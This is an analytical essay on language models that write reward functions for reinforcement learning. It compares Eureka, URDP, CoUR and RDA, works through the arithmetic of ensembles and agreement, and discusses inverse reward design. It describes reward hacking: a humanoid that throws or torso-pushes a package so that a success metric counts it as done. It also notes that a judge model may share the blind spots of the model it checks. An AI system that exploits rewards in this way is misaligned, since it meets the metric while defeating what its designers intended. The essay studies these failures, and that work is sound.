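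In a separate test, they removed one type of warning at a time, and the results show how noisy these measurements can be. Removing the warning about stalled learning lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could never have appeared in such short training runs. Removing the reward-hacking warning raised success to 100%, but this is weak evidence that the warning did harm, since each figure also came from only three runs.

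Eureka also did better with more detailed feedback. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task metric, without the history of each reward term, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%.

The list of failure types comes from human knowledge and includes rewarding the agent on every step, an error that human designers made long before language models did. So an error that models share with people can be one of the easiest to remove, as long as someone has noticed it and written it down. These experiments don't show whether a list helps with errors that the metric misses, because Wang and colleagues judged every revision by whether the agent solved the puzzle.

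### Starting from an engineer's reward

If people and models have different weaknesses, they should do better together. Ma and colleagues tested this on several two-handed tasks, some where the human reward worked better and some where Eureka's did. They replaced Eureka's first-round output with the human-written function and let the search continue. On every task, the resulting reward outperformed both the human reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch.

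This result led Ma and colleagues to suggest that people choose the right quantities but are less good at combining them. If people and GPT-4 had exactly the same strengths and weaknesses, an engineer's code would give GPT-4 little that it couldn't have written itself.

But selection could produce much of this improvement. Eureka replaces its best function only when a new one scores higher on the metric, so a search that starts from the human reward is unlikely to end with a worse one. Even random edits to that function would include a few improvements, and Eureka would keep them.

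The comparison with Eureka working from scratch is more informative, because both searches used selection. Still, any search might benefit from a good starting point, whoever wrote it. To control for this, another search would need to start from a model-written function with the same score as the human one, and that control is missing. If the human function still led to a better result, that would be fairly good evidence that the engineer had contributed something the model lacked.

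Revision seems to improve results beyond what selection alone achieves. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, two rounds of 16 candidates did better than a single round of 32 on both sets of tasks. That comparison started from GPT-4's own functions, though, so it doesn't show that people and models complement each other.

Starting from human code also passes on whatever the engineer left out. In the kettle example described earlier, GPT-4's first revision still measured only the quantities the engineer had chosen. The task metric for these two-handed tasks records only success or failure. If the engineer overlooked spilled water and the metric didn't count it either, GPT-4 would get no feedback from the search that a penalty for it was needed.

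### Several drafts and several models

Asking for several drafts works well when each draft has a reasonable chance of being sound. Wang and colleagues had Claude write three reward functions independently, gave each a short training run and kept the best. This raised success on DoorKey-8×8 from 58.3% to 92.3%, and on KeyCorridor from 31.2% to 60.1%. Full diagnosis led to higher success on both puzzles, but the differences could be due to chance.

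Wang and colleagues attribute the lower KeyCorridor figure to systematic flaws that independent candidates often share. They did not measure this, but a rough calculation shows what to expect if drafts failed independently. It assumes that every draft either works perfectly or fails completely, and that a short run always identifies one that works. On DoorKey-8×8, all three drafts would then fail 0.417³, or 7%, of the time, for a success rate of 93%. The same calculation gives 67% on KeyCorridor. The actual results were 92.3% and 60.1%, and the seven-point gap on KeyCorridor is well within chance over ten runs.

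The drafts therefore behaved much like independent draws. They may still share a flaw, which would show up in how often a single draft fails. On KeyCorridor, a single draft failed more than two-thirds of the time under these assumptions. Even at that rate, drawing three drafts helps a good deal.

An engineer could also combine reward functions from several models instead of choosing one. Suppose model i writes

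Rᵢ = R* + b + eᵢ

where R* is the intended reward, b is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is that model's own error. Averaging n functions gives R* + b plus the average of the individual errors. If those errors are independent, they largely cancel as n grows, but b stays the same. An ensemble can reduce bias when its members are biased in different directions, but it can't average away a bias they share.

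Averaging can even preserve an error that only some of the models make. Suppose three models write reward functions for DoorKey-8×8 that are identical except that two give 0.02 for each step forward and the third gives nothing. The average gives about 0.013 per step. With γ at 0.99, an endless stream of these rewards has a discounted total of 1.33, which is more than the goal's reward of about 1.

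Taking the lowest of the three rewards at every step would remove the per-step bonus. It would also keep a penalty for touching lava even if only one model had included it. But it would keep a single model's mistaken penalty too, such as GPT-4's backwards penalty on speed. Neither method would help if all three models included the per-step bonus or all three omitted the lava penalty.

### When agreement counts as reliability

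Some recent systems treat agreement between drafts as a sign that the drafts are right. In URDP, the model writes K reward functions, and each reward term gets an uncertainty score of roughly

U = 1 − (number of drafts with a matching term)/K

Two terms match if their text or their meaning is at least 95% similar. A term that appears in 15 of 16 drafts scores about 0.06, and one that appears in a single draft scores about 0.94.

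Yang and colleagues argue that a model with good knowledge of a task gives consistent answers, so consistent drafts are reliable and need little refinement. URDP limits the number of training simulations for each function by combining the scores of the function's terms and multiplying the result by the maximum number allowed. If the maximum is 20, a function with a combined score of 0.9 can have up to 18 simulations, and one with 0.1 can have only 2.

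This makes sense for random slips, which are unlikely to recur in the same form in most drafts. But if an inherited misconception appears in nearly every draft, URDP will test it the least.

The policy seems to do little harm to performance on the task metric. URDP reached its best rewards with about half as many simulations as Eureka, and it needed more simulations to do equally well without the uncertainty scores. But these results don't cover errors that the metric misses, and running fewer simulations also gives people fewer chances to notice odd behaviour.

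Yang and colleagues also found that the terms on which drafts differed most were often missing from the benchmarks' human-written rewards. These included a penalty on angular velocity for a robot hand, a penalty on joint speed for a four-legged robot, and a progress bonus for opening a cabinet. When they removed the angular velocity penalty from the hand's reward, the trained policies did worse.

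If the model's unusual reward terms are the ones people didn't use, the terms it writes repeatedly are probably closer to what people wrote. Agreement between drafts would then partly measure how conventional a term is, and a mistake common among human designers would look reliable because many drafts repeat it.

This is suggestive but far from conclusive. Yang and colleagues name only four unusual terms, and people and models may find the same terms obvious for a task. The unusual terms aren't new to human designers either. OpenAI used a progress bonus to train its block-turning hand in 2018.

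*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* describes a framework called CoUR, which asks the model for alternatives when the versions of a reward term differ and keeps the most consistent one. This could replace a correct minority version with a common mistake. Suppose there is one right way and one wrong way to write a term, and each of 15 versions is independently wrong with probability 0.6. The majority will be wrong 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a version chosen at random. If each version is wrong with probability 0.4, the majority will be wrong 21% of the time.

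CoUR needed 20% fewer training rounds with its uncertainty scores than without them, but this measures how quickly it reached a given result on the benchmarks. An engineer looking for inherited errors might instead spend more time reading the terms that appear in every draft.

### Watching what the robot does

Some errors are obvious in a video even though they don't affect the score. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, the reward-writing system mentioned earlier, which was designed to catch such errors. RDA uses GPT-5, which can interpret images as well as text. The system splits an instruction into stages, writes candidate rewards, trains policies on them and analyzes recordings of the results. It then scores each stage, describes what went wrong and revises the code.

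Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, both running on GPT-5, and with the human-written dense rewards from two benchmarks. ManiSkill has robot arms working at a table, and HumanoidBench has a humanoid doing longer tasks. They measured success with each benchmark's own metric. To measure alignment, they used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which watched videos of each policy and rated how well the robot had followed its instructions. They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

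| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka had the highest success rate but a much lower alignment score than RDA. One instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a goal. The humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package instead. The benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the goal.

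It isn't clear whether the human reward had the same flaw. According to a caption in the paper, the human and Eureka rewards both succeeded by making the humanoid kick or throw the package, which would be a shared error. But according to the introduction, the human reward got the humanoid to the box without completing the delivery. The paper also gives two sets of averages for the human rewards on HumanoidBench, with success at either 0.05 or 0.08 and alignment at either 0.16 or 0.25. Both sets are low, and neither shows how the humanoid moved this package.

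RDA's own early policy had a different problem. It delivered the package every time by leaning on it with its torso, and its alignment score was only 0.30. After watching the recordings, GPT-5 changed the code to require contact from both hands:

c = min(left contact, right contact)

It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by c. If one hand touches the box fully and the other doesn't touch it at all, the average contact is 0.5 but the minimum is 0, so the humanoid gets no reward for moving the box. Over several rounds, the alignment score rose to 0.68. The success rate was already at its maximum, so a search that used only the task metric could not have detected any improvement from this change.

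Most of the improvement seems to come from the videos. On the package task and another that involves plugging in a charger, a version of Eureka that continued training from its best earlier policy had an average alignment of 0.35. Adding analysis of the videos raised it to 0.82.

These figures may overstate RDA's performance, because RDA chooses rewards using GPT-5's ratings of its videos, and GPT-4.1 then judges the final policies. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make similar errors on multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4.1 could miss the same flaws as GPT-5. Eureka did not receive ratings of this kind. Judgments from human viewers would be a better test, like those of the 20 people who compared Eureka's running humanoids.

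A video also may not show how hard a robot is pressing on a package or how much strain its motors are under. GPT-5 checks the recordings against the instruction, so it may ignore something that the instruction doesn't mention. Lee and colleagues partly address this by telling the model to look for unintended strategies, such as crawling when the robot should walk.

Even with the videos, RDA sometimes failed to fix a familiar problem. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. Claude's bonus for holding a key had a similar effect.

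### Treating a written reward as evidence

The checks described so far are meant to improve the written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead proposes a robot that treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted and remains unsure about situations the designer probably hadn't considered.

The method assumes that the designer chose her reward because it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If R* is the intended reward, the probability that she writes R is

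P(R | R*) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the return, measured by R*, of a robot that follows R in that environment. The number β measures how reliably she picks good rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from R to the intended rewards that could plausibly have led her to write it. If there was no lava in her environment, rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it fit the evidence equally well. A cautious robot can therefore avoid lava even though the written reward doesn't mention it.

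It would be natural to add a language model's reward as a second piece of evidence. If Rₕ is the human reward and Rₘ is the model's, the simplest way is to multiply their probabilities:

P(Rₕ | R*) × P(Rₘ | R*)

This is correct only if the human's and the model's choices are independent once R* is fixed. Otherwise, the second factor must be P(Rₘ | R*, Rₕ), the probability that the model writes Rₘ given both the intended reward R* and the human's reward Rₕ.

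Suppose a robot is unsure whether its owner cares about scratches on the furniture, and starts by giving this a probability of 50%. A designer who knows that scratches don't matter never writes a penalty for them. One who knows that they do matter forgets the penalty half the time. If the human reward has no penalty, the probability that scratches matter falls to

(0.5 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

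Suppose the model's reward has no penalty either. If the model omits needed penalties independently of the human, the probability falls to 20%. If the model omits a needed penalty 80% of the time when the human has forgotten it, the probability falls only to 29%. If the model always repeats the human's omission, the probability stays at 33%, because the second reward adds no information.

A robot that wrongly assumed the model's errors were independent of the human's would be too confident that scratching the furniture was acceptable. In this example, the human and the model penalize scratches only when scratches matter, so if the model's reward included a penalty, the robot would know that they do. When scratches matter and the human has forgotten them, an independent model would include the penalty half the time, while a model that usually omits it when the human does would include it only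 one time in five.
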